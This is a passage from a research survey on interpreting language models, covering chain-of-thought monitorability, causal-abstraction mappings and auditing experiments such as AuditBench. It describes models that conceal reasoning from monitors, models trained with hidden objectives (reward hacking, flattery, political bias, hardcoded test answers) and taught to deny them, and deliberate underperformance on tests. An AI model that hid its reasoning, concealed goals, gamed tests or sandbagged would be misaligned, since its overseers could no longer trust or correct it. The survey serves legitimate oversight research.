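A model can use a hint like the professor's without writing anything, because it only has to copy an option from the prompt, but it may have to write out a longer calculation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains this by how information moves through a transformer. Within a pass, information goes from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. The result of a high layer can reach a low layer only by affecting which token the model writes, since that token enters at the bottom in the next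 pass. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the previous one must therefore go through the text.

In the puzzle about who holds a key after a series of handovers, a network with 60 layers that followed one handover per layer could follow only 60. To follow 100 this way, it would have to write down who had the key at some point and continue from there. But the network could instead work out, for every person at once, where the key would be two handovers later, then combine these results to cover four handovers, then eight, and reach 100 in about seven rounds. So researchers can't tell from the number of steps in a textbook solution whether a model needs to write them down. They have to stop it from writing and see whether it fails.

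Several experiments support the idea that written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons and colleagues showed the same year that on sufficiently difficult tasks the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation, so models have to reveal their reasoning. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, modified the hint experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). When using the hint took complex reasoning, the models almost always wrote that reasoning down. METR also built a detector that could usually tell when a model had used a hint, even if the model didn't write that it had.

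METR suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. This view fits the evidence better than trusting or dismissing the text as a whole. It also explains how the hint experiments and METR's results can both be right, since they used clues of very different difficulty. But it gives little reassurance about easy tasks, which a model may be able to do without a scratchpad. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, didn't need one for most of the tasks that Vankov and colleagues gave it.

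Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, the text may leave out something important. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model could write down harmless reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations, or use ordinary words with private meanings. They think current models mostly use words as people do, because the models first learned from human text, but nothing in the transformer's design requires this.

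### Monitorability

Safety researchers often need a chain of thought only to be monitorable, meaning that a person or program reading it would notice if the model were planning to misbehave. A monitorable chain of thought doesn't have to be a fully faithful report. It could misdescribe how the model adds and still reveal a plan to cheat on a test. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes tracking two aspects of monitorability: legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that the answer requires).

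Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might be monitorable. It may need to write its reasoning down, or it may only tend to. The tendency is easier to lose. Training that penalizes suspicious-looking reasoning could teach a model to leave out the suspicious parts without behaving any better, and penalizing length could make it skip steps. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't directly reward the text for looking good, but enough of it might make the text drift away from readable English. The need to write could also disappear if developers adopted designs that feed internal vectors, instead of words, back into the network.

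OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, though preserving monitorability remained a core goal.

### Representations that a model could put into words

Anthropic researchers have since looked inside models for content that a chain of thought could express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a new lens for reading activations. It estimates how a small change in a layer's vector would affect the words the model writes, either immediately or later in the text, averaged over a thousand passages. The logit lens instead skips the remaining layers. The new lens gives one direction in the layer for each token in the vocabulary. A strong activation in the direction for "spider" means the model is disposed to write "spider" in a suitable context.

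Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 when given the phrase "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs". The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the model's middle layers. When researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

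These representations make up a small part of what goes on in the model. In one experiment, the team split the model's internal vector for a concept into a part that the lens could express as words and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. But swapping in another concept's expressible part put that concept among the model's five likeliest outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent when the team swapped the remainder.

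Other tasks did not use the expressible part. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model could also break lines at the right width without any sign of a character count in the lens. The count appeared once the researchers asked the model for it.

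Ericsson and Simon made much the same distinction between results and automatic steps in people. That distinction would also help explain the addition case. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in later and later layers. A model might be able to report such intermediate results without having access to how it got 21 from 4 and 17. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this for Haiku's two paths, so this explanation remains a guess.

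One of their experiments directly supports the scratchpad view. They suppressed the strongest expressible representations while Sonnet 4.5 solved school math problems. Its performance fell much less when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because the written steps held results that it would otherwise have had to keep internally.

A model may not write down something that it could put into words. The researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer by choosing an option that it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88 percent of cases the model argued for the option without objecting. The lens can reveal content that the text leaves out, but it reads only concepts that have a one-token name. It shows which concepts are active, but not how they relate to one another. In roughly the first third of the layers, it produced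 mostly noise. The researchers don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model, partly because a well-practiced harmful behavior might bypass the expressible representations, just as line-breaking does.

### Testing the text by changing it

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses its written reasoning is to edit the text and let the model continue. This works like an interchange intervention on activations, but it requires no access to the weights. Suppose a model working on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 has written that the sum in brackets is 21, and the experimenter changes this to 23. If the model relies on the written number, it should double 23 to get 46, then add 7 to get 53. If it still answers 49, it may not have used the text, or it may have corrected the error. A model that writes "wait, that should be 21" is still using the text, so the experimenter has to read the continuation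 as well as the answer.

Different edits test different claims about the text.

| Edit | Expected result if the model uses the text as it reads |
|---|---|
| Stop the text early | The model fails on problems with steps still to do |
| Change an intermediate result | Later results change to match, or the model openly corrects it |
| Reword the text but keep its meaning | The answer stays the same |
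| Replace the text with filler of equal length | The model does worse |
| Keep the hint, but insert reasoning written without it | The answer follows the reasoning, not the hint |

Rewording the reasoning tests whether it has private meanings, since a code that depended on exact words would probably not survive the change. Replacing it with filler tests whether the content matters or the model just benefits from extra forward passes. The last edit tests whether the hint can affect the answer without going through the text. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) as evidence that this can happen, because a biasing feature of the prompt changed the answers while the reasoning stayed roughly the same.

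Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and found that the answer's dependence on the text varied greatly between tasks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models often reached the correct answer despite such changes. In one family of models, a model with 13 billion weights depended more on its text than smaller and larger ones did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* questions whether this dependence measures faithfulness. Low dependence is easy to misread, because a model that already knows the answer will give it with or without the text. The measure therefore partly reflects how easy the model finds the questions.

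*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that tests of this kind measure whether outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. The objection is fair for experiments that only compare a model's answers with its explanations. Editing the reasoning text tests more than consistency, because the text is an input to every later pass, so a change in the answer shows that those passes depend on it.

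If the answer changes as the written steps predict, the text constrains the algorithmic level by showing some of the intermediate results and the order in which the model uses them. It doesn't show how the model gets from one written result to the next, just as the digits the carry program writes down don't show whether it finds 7 + 8 by counting or by looking it up in a table of single-digit sums. If the answer doesn't depend on the text, the text is only another output, so it is evidence only about the computational level, namely what the model writes in response to each prompt.

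These experiments require a model that shows its raw reasoning and lets the experimenter edit it, which for outsiders usually means an open model.

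## Which mappings between a network and an algorithm should count

A researcher who claims that a network runs a particular algorithm needs a mapping, a rule that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if we accept every mapping, an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton, the kind of machine that Moore studied.

A two-state machine can track whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. Given the symbols 1, 1, 0 and 1, it goes through the states odd, even, even and odd. Suppose a rock in the sun warms from 10.0 to 10.1, 10.2 and then 10.3 degrees. If we label 10.0 and 10.3 degrees "odd" and 10.1 and 10.2 degrees "even", the rock has gone through the machine's states in the right order. With other labels, the same rock would count as some other machine.

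David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a mapping must also hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. If the third symbol had been a 1, the machine would have gone into the state "odd". The rock would still have been at 10.2 degrees, which we labeled "even", so the mapping fails.

A notebook would pass this test, though. Suppose somebody writes down every symbol as it arrives, and we label the page "odd" whenever it contains an odd number of 1s. The label is right for any input, but the notebook only stores symbols. We could also label its pages as the states of any other machine that takes the same input.

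*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains that Chalmers also required a system to have parts matching the components of the computation's state, with the same causal relations among them. A system that runs the carry program would need a part that holds the carried digit. Changing only that part should change the tens digit of the answer and leave the last digit alone. The notebook has no such part, because its page contains only the numbers to be added.

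### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues make these conditions precise with the idea of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, under a given mapping, if interventions on the two always have matching effects:

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

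Their example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists use with children and animals. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. A simple circuit solves the task by checking whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and then whether those two results are the same.

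Geiger and colleagues show that a small ReLU network implements this circuit. Its inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and its first four hidden units compute

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. Let p be h₁ + h₂ and q be h₃ + h₄. The remaining units compute y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), and the network's answer is "yes" if y is 0. (The network solves the task only if the last term has a minus sign.) Under the mapping, the first pair counts as matching if h₁ equals h₂, and the second pair counts as matching if h₃ equals h₄.

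An interchange intervention tests this mapping by replacing h₁ and h₂ with their values from another input.

| Run | Inputs | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Source | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |

The answer after the swap differs from both original answers, as the circuit predicts. In the base run, the first pair matches and the second doesn't. Changing the verdict on the first pair to "no match" makes the two verdicts agree, so the circuit's answer becomes "yes".

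Researchers score a mapping by its interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. The mapping above scores 100 percent. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing would score about 50 percent.

Trained networks seldom keep each step of a computation in its own set of units. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, researchers could not match the circuit's steps to separate sets of units, but they could match them to separate sets of new axes after rotating the activations, which means describing the activations along those axes. Suppose that one unit holds s + c and another holds s − c, where c is a carried digit and s is some other quantity. If s is 3 and c is 1, the units hold 4 and 2. A researcher can recover c as half the difference between them, change it to 0, and set both units to 3. This removes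 the carry without affecting s, although neither unit holds the carry by itself.

For larger networks, researchers find the mapping by training it. In a method called distributed alignment search, they make many swaps and adjust the mapping automatically until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The mapping must be reversible so that researchers can turn the altered values back into activations.

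### Why an unrestricted mapping proves nothing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it. The proof covers interchange interventions and makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as texts and digital images do.
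2. Different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail because some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but this seems to be rare.

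The proof begins much like the notebook example. Since a layer's activations identify the input, the mapping can recode them so that each number in the new code alone identifies the whole input. Any of these numbers can then stand for any step of any algorithm, because the input determines the result of every step. For example, if the input is 27 + 38, the carry must be 1.

Swaps are the difficult part, because they mix numbers from different inputs. In a mapping for the carry program, one number might stand for the carry and another for everything else. After a swap, the first might identify 52 + 31 and the second 27 + 38. No real input produces that combination, but it still determines the carry program's answer, which is 55. The mapping has to turn the combination back into activations, and it can choose any activations from which the later layers produce 55. Such activations always exist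 by the third assumption. Each answer also has more sets of activations than there are combinations that need one, because a slight change to the activations leaves the answer the same. Repeating this construction layer by layer completes the proof.

In this construction, the mapping computes the algorithm's answers and the network only outputs them. Anderson's rival theories of mental images also depended on translating one representation into another and back, but they only had to match a person's behavior. Sutter's mappings also match the effects of interventions that no psychologist could perform on a person. Intervening on a network therefore doesn't identify its algorithm unless we limit which mappings count.

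### Mappings for networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training would find such mappings. They compared mappings that leave the activations unchanged, linear mappings, and non-linear mappings. The non-linear mappings were reversible neural networks.

They first trained a network with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality, using lists of four numbers as the objects. With linear mappings, the circuit matched the early layers well but the third layer much less well. Someone who used only these mappings might conclude that the third layer no longer held a separate result for each pair. With non-linear mappings, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The choice of mapping can therefore affect where a variable seems to be in a network.

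The team also applied the method to untrained networks with random weights, and the most complex mappings still scored over 80 percent. Simpler mappings reached high scores only as training went on.

Sutter and colleagues found even more extreme results for language models. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like the one about Mary and John used to study GPT-2 small. The proposed algorithm determines whether the first or second person mentioned is doing the giving, then picks the other. Non-linear mappings scored 100 percent for models of every size before any training. The mappings also matched the algorithm to the two smallest models after training, even though those models never learned the task.

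An untrained model can't choose the right name, so that ability must have come from the mapping. These models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, which requires correct answers on ordinary inputs. But the score counts runs in which the researchers swap something, and the mapping can affect the answer through each swap.

The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer mapping scored nearly 100 percent before and throughout training. Mappings with one or two layers eventually reached a perfect score. Linear mappings came close only at the end, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Training evidently made the relevant information easier to extract, but this didn't show in the eight-layer mapping's score because it was always near the maximum.

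For one algorithm, every mapping scored around 50 percent, apparently because the mappings were too small. This algorithm copies the first object in the hierarchical equality task and works out the answer from that copy and the other three objects. When Sutter's team used only 1,000 training examples, however, a non-linear mapping scored over 99 percent on those examples, presumably by memorizing them. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it will work on other inputs. Geiger and colleagues emphasize how hard the search was, but it was hard only for this algorithm, not for the others the team tried.

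### Linear mappings

The most common restriction is to allow only linear mappings, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results. The proof fails under this restriction because a linear mapping can't send each mixed combination to whatever activations give the desired answer.

There is also reason to expect linear mappings to find what a network uses. A unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of activations, so it can immediately use anything stored linearly. Neuroscientists make a similar argument for reading brain recordings linearly. Researchers have used linear mappings to find variables in language models for many tasks, including arithmetic and recalling facts.

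However, some networks don't store information this way. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encoded each symbol as a vector whose direction represented which symbol it was and whose size represented its position. Suppose the first symbol adds 1 along its own direction and the second adds 0.1. The sequence AA then gives 1.1 along A's direction. Both positions use the same directions, so no linear mapping can separate the first symbol from the second. A researcher who allowed only linear mappings would wrongly conclude that the network didn't store the two symbols separately.

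Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a variable non-linearly and uses it. This is limited support for allowing only linear mappings, because most searches used linear mappings and would have missed such a variable. Linear mappings may also learn part of the task themselves, since in some of Sutter's experiments they scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

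### Simple mappings and untrained networks

Another approach is to allow non-linear mappings but limit their complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations, because a powerful probe might learn to compute the property instead of reading it from the activations. The remedies they proposed included reporting how accuracy rises with the probe's complexity and measuring how much information it takes to describe the probe. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled and has returned with mappings.

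We need some limit on how complicated a mapping can be, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't set one. Eight layers were clearly too many for the Pythia model, but a different network might need a complicated mapping. What counts as complicated also depends on which operations we treat as basic. If people had set a limit for the networks that learned modular multiplication before anyone thought of discrete logarithms, it might have excluded the right account.

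It would be more natural to ask whether the mapping does the algorithm's work.

 

In the notebook example, the mapping does the computation itself, because whoever labels the pages has to count the 1s. Similarly, if a network's activations store only the digits 7 and 8, a mapping that finds the carry in them has to add the digits, so the match is no evidence that the network adds. Checking whether the mapping does the computation is easy for the notebook but hard for a trained mapping with several layers, because a researcher would first have to interpret the mapping.

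Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy avoids some of these problems. If a mapping of a given complexity scores 95 percent on the trained network and 80 percent on the untrained one, only the 15-point difference can reflect what the network learned. This comparison would have shown that the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models were uninformative.

Comparing scores from the trained and untrained networks can also mislead. If both scores are near 100 percent, the comparison can't show a difference, even if the trained network really does run the algorithm. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training had confined their activations to fewer directions, which made the information harder for the mapping to reach. The comparison therefore partly measures how accessible the input is. It also gives no reason to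 choose between two rival algorithms if both match the trained network better than the untrained one.

### Predicting behavior on new kinds of input

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter's theorem but don't think it calls for a stricter definition of implementation. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if any mapping between the two fits, since the mapping lets researchers control the network in the algorithm's terms. But many implementation claims that meet this standard explain very little.

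They illustrate this with a second circuit for hierarchical equality. It checks whether the first pair matches, but then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without a separate check on the second pair. We can still define a verdict on the second pair by saying that the pair matches whenever the first verdict equals the final answer. Under this mapping, the second circuit implements the first. However, to change the verdict on the first pair, the researcher now has to both overwrite its value and replace the rule that produces the final answer.

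Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should help predict what a system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child does the task by comparing each pair and then comparing the verdicts, the child should also succeed with shapes and arrows. A failure would suggest that the original account was too general. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about a translation model whose handling of gender might be based on gender itself or on professions. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, and researchers can decide between them only by testing their different predictions on new data.

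Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the 410-million-weight Pythia model. In their main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the mapping's training data. When they tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a mapping that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, non-linear mappings still scored 100 percent, and linear ones did reasonably well.

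This is the most useful result in the debate so far, because changing the names separated the trained model from the untrained one without ruling out non-linear mappings. But the change was small and was tested on only one model and one algorithm. A harder test would be to train equally complex mappings for two rival algorithms and check whether both still work with new names.

Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) used internal variables to predict a language model's answers on unfamiliar versions of a task. According to Geiger and colleagues, Huang's team used only linear mappings and found that locating the variables helped prediction even where other methods could struggle. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two others may then be given prices in Turkish lira. Roughly speaking, it succeeds when it applies its existing method to the new prices. This supports the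 idea that at least some mappings find variables that the model relies on across different versions of a task.

### When a good predictor is not the mechanism

A researcher can predict a model's behavior correctly without having found the mechanism. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could follow either of two rules. The counting rule accepts a string with equally many opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "())", but only the counting rule accepts ")(".

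The rules agree on all of the million training strings, so the models could get them right with either rule. Li and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 strings where the rules disagree. Most models fell into two clear groups, one for each rule. A third, smaller group relied on the first bracket alone, although these models must have used a better method on familiar strings.

To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked at its attention heads, the parts of each layer that determine which earlier tokens the layer draws information from. Some heads distinguished places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other places. If a model had a head that did this on familiar strings, the model usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. This was true both among two-layer models and among three-layer models. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned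 the nesting rule.

To test the natural interpretation that these heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly. As expected, this made models worse at following the rule if their heads had consistently focused on the violations in the new strings. But it improved models with a more common type of head, whose focus depended on how the string ended. Those heads had made the models worse at following the rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. The researchers suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

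The team again found a property that predicted behavior but had little effect on it, this time in 79 language models that turned statements into questions. Models with an attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", usually followed the grammatical rule on new sentences. But removing that focus hardly changed their behavior.

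Li and colleagues conclude that predicting behavior on new inputs is a worthwhile goal even without a causal account. That is reasonable if the aim is to know when a model will fail, but such predictions help less with finding the algorithm. The heads predicted which rule a model would follow, and each rule is a function from strings to answers that many algorithms could compute. The method also required hundreds of models with known behavior, which nobody has for a leading language model.

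Predictions for more capable models are still weak. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) proposed a contest to predict from a model's internals whether it would still solve an olympiad problem after changes such as new numbers. They tried two simple methods on a model with eight billion weights. A classifier that read the model's activations was right 58 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 points. One that used signs of the model's confidence was right 69 percent of the time, with a margin of about 10 points. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The better method didn't identify any algorithm, so even a much higher score would not by itself show that someone had found the right mapping.

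### What a restriction leaves open

Restricting which mappings count can rule out many algorithms, but usually more than one remains, as with the XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied. Some of the remaining accounts are compatible. In Sutter's experiments, the network matched both the full equality circuit and a less detailed version that has a separate step only for the first pair. Other accounts, like the Clock and the Pizza, involve different intermediate states, and researchers need further experiments to tell them apart.

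Evidence can also help researchers choose a restriction, as long as the test doesn't assume the answer. Finding many variables with linear mappings can't show that networks store everything linearly. But researchers can train linear and non-linear mappings on the same inputs and compare them on new kinds of input. In Sutter's test with new names, the non-linear mappings did at least as well, so that test gives no reason to require linearity. Linear mappings would be preferable if they did better across many models and tasks. Geiger and colleagues expect that the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

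The strictest version of this test would repeat the interchange interventions on the new inputs and not only predict answers. A mapping trained on shapes and faces would have to identify the verdict on a pair of arrows, and swapping that verdict would have to change the answer as the circuit predicts. This would test the proposed steps as well as the function, and would expose a mapping that had memorized its training examples.

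If a mapping fails on new inputs, it might have been wrong from the start, or the network might handle those inputs with different parts. In Li's experiments, the heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings still did so on unfamiliar ones 77 percent of the time, and some of them reversed which brackets they focused on. Evening out attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but often had large effects on unfamiliar ones. A mapping that is right for one kind of input can therefore be wrong for another, and researchers can only test the kinds they think of.

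## Whether auditors with internal access find more

Auditors often don't need a full account of a model's algorithm, because they mainly want to know whether the model will do something harmful on untested inputs. That question is about the function the model computes. Casper and colleagues claim that internal access helps answer it, and researchers have tested this claim by giving auditors different kinds of access and comparing what they find.

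### Planted behaviors

Suppose two teams audit a commercial model, and the team with access to the weights reports a problem that the other team didn't. The problem may be real, or the team may have misread the activations, and nobody has a list of the model's actual problems to check against. Researchers can set up a test with a known answer by training a model to have a hidden behavior, then asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it.

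Planted behaviors may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant them with a short round of extra training on a narrow topic. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Julian Minder and colleagues that such training changes only a small part of a model's representations, in interpretable ways. A tendency that develops over a long training run on many tasks may leave more diffuse traces. Researchers also sometimes train the model on documents that describe the planted behavior, so the model learns a description of the behavior as well as the behavior itself. A model that learned to flatter because users rated flattery highly may never have been trained on a description of its flattery.

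Planted behaviors may be harder to find than accidental ones in one respect. Researchers often train the model to deny planted behaviors, since auditors could otherwise find them by asking. The model may not have been trained to deny a habit that arose by accident.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means seeking a high score in training whether or not the result is what the developers wanted. Four teams then tried to find the objective, and three succeeded. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only API access, so it could only send prompts and read outputs, as Goyal, Cen and Ho point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute.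 But How Much?* (2026).

| | Without training data | With training data |
|---|---|---|
| API only | One team, which failed | No team |
| Weights | No team | Three teams, which all succeeded |

The result suggests that more access helps, but it doesn't show which kind of access mattered. Sheshadri and colleagues, who adapted the exercise's training method, describe it as training on documents about the behavior. An auditor with the data might find such documents through a text search, without examining the weights. The weights might still help if some internal feature indicated which topic to search for. Including a team with only the weights and a team with only the data would have shown how much each contributed. For example, if the team with only the data had succeeded as quickly as the teams with both, the weights would have added little.

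There was also only one API team. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, the API team had a one in four chance of being that team.

Sheshadri and colleagues mention another exercise, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Behavioral tests are weakest in such cases because the only evidence they provide is the models' failures.

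### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional AI called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another flatters every user. They planted each behavior by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

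The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and set that model's instructions, and in most conditions it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any guess described the hidden behavior. The team ran the agent 16 times on each audited model, or 896 times per tool.

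Three of the tools use only the model's outputs but depart from ordinary chat. In text completion, the model continues a document that has no chat formatting. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. The agent could use these tools directly or through a helper model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

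| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of the three output tools, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with the helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with the helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with the helper | 51.6% |

The best tool, text completion with the helper, did well mainly because of how the researchers had planted the behaviors. It succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 82.6 percent of runs on those with the tougher training. Its overall rate was 58.0 percent, which implies an average of only about 31 percent on models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's faults can easily write another. In effect, the tool recovered some of the training data from the model's outputs, so an auditor may benefit from that data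 without having access to it.

Of the five internal tools, one used a sparse autoencoder to label features in the activations, and another used the logit lens. A third, the activation oracle, is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The other two used steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push the model toward some property, in this case honesty or confessing.

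On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained on conversations and given the same milder training, they made almost no difference. With the tougher training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the internal tools than with chat alone. On models trained on conversations and given the tougher training, no tool, including the output tools, beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

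Results varied widely between behaviors. With chat alone, the agent detected one model's opposition to AI regulation in one run out of 16. It succeeded in eight runs with the autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with the activation oracle. But text completion and prefilling with the helper each succeeded in 15. No internal tool helped the agent detect another behavior, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. User sampling with the helper revealed it in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 on models with the milder training. The models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent what to test next.

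AuditBench tests only a few ways to use weights. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle all use activations from 50 general prompts. If a behavior appears only in a special context, those activations may contain no sign of it. The team also refined the tools on 12 models, all with the milder training against confession, which might partly explain why the tools did worse on the others. Since every model had a hidden behavior and the agent had ten guesses, the success rates don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model.

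### Useful evidence that auditors don't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found accurate clues in some tools' output when they examined it separately, but those tools didn't help the agent find more behaviors. The team calls this the "tool-to-agent gap" and gives three reasons for it.

The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper. When it had prefilling, it often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper applied these techniques for the agent, which is why the same technique could be the best tool with the helper but useless without it.

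Misleading results also wasted the agent's effort. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Its success rate with steering fell to 22.3 percent. Petri, a purely behavioral tool that gave the agent summaries of test conversations, had a similar effect. With Petri, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and its success rate was 30.9 percent.

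The last reason is that a clue is much easier to recognize for someone who already knows the answer. One model wrote code that contained the expected test results instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder produced a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of programming contests. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tried a problem that would have revealed the behavior. A more capable auditor might have done so. Success in these tests therefore depends on the auditor as well as the evidence, and the figures for Haiku 4.5 may be a poor guide to how well a stronger model or a human expert would do.

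### What access can be traded for

Companies resist giving auditors internal access because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues therefore asked whether more queries or more computing power could make up for less access. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to answer the audit's question. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries, and the probe's input, which ranged from the model's answer alone, to its logits or probabilities, to the activations of more and more layers.

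The first task, on fairness, was to estimate how much a model's average predictions differ between two groups of people. More queries reduced the typical error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large, and larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. Suppose a model approves 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. An auditor who tests 50 applicants from each group will typically misestimate the 20-point gap by about 10 points. With 5,000 from each group, the typical error is about 1 point. Knowing how the model reached each decision would improve the estimate very little.

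In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes manipulated the answer by returning the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose an input for which the model made the opposite decision with about the same confidence. They measured success as the probability that the probe gave a random manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.50.

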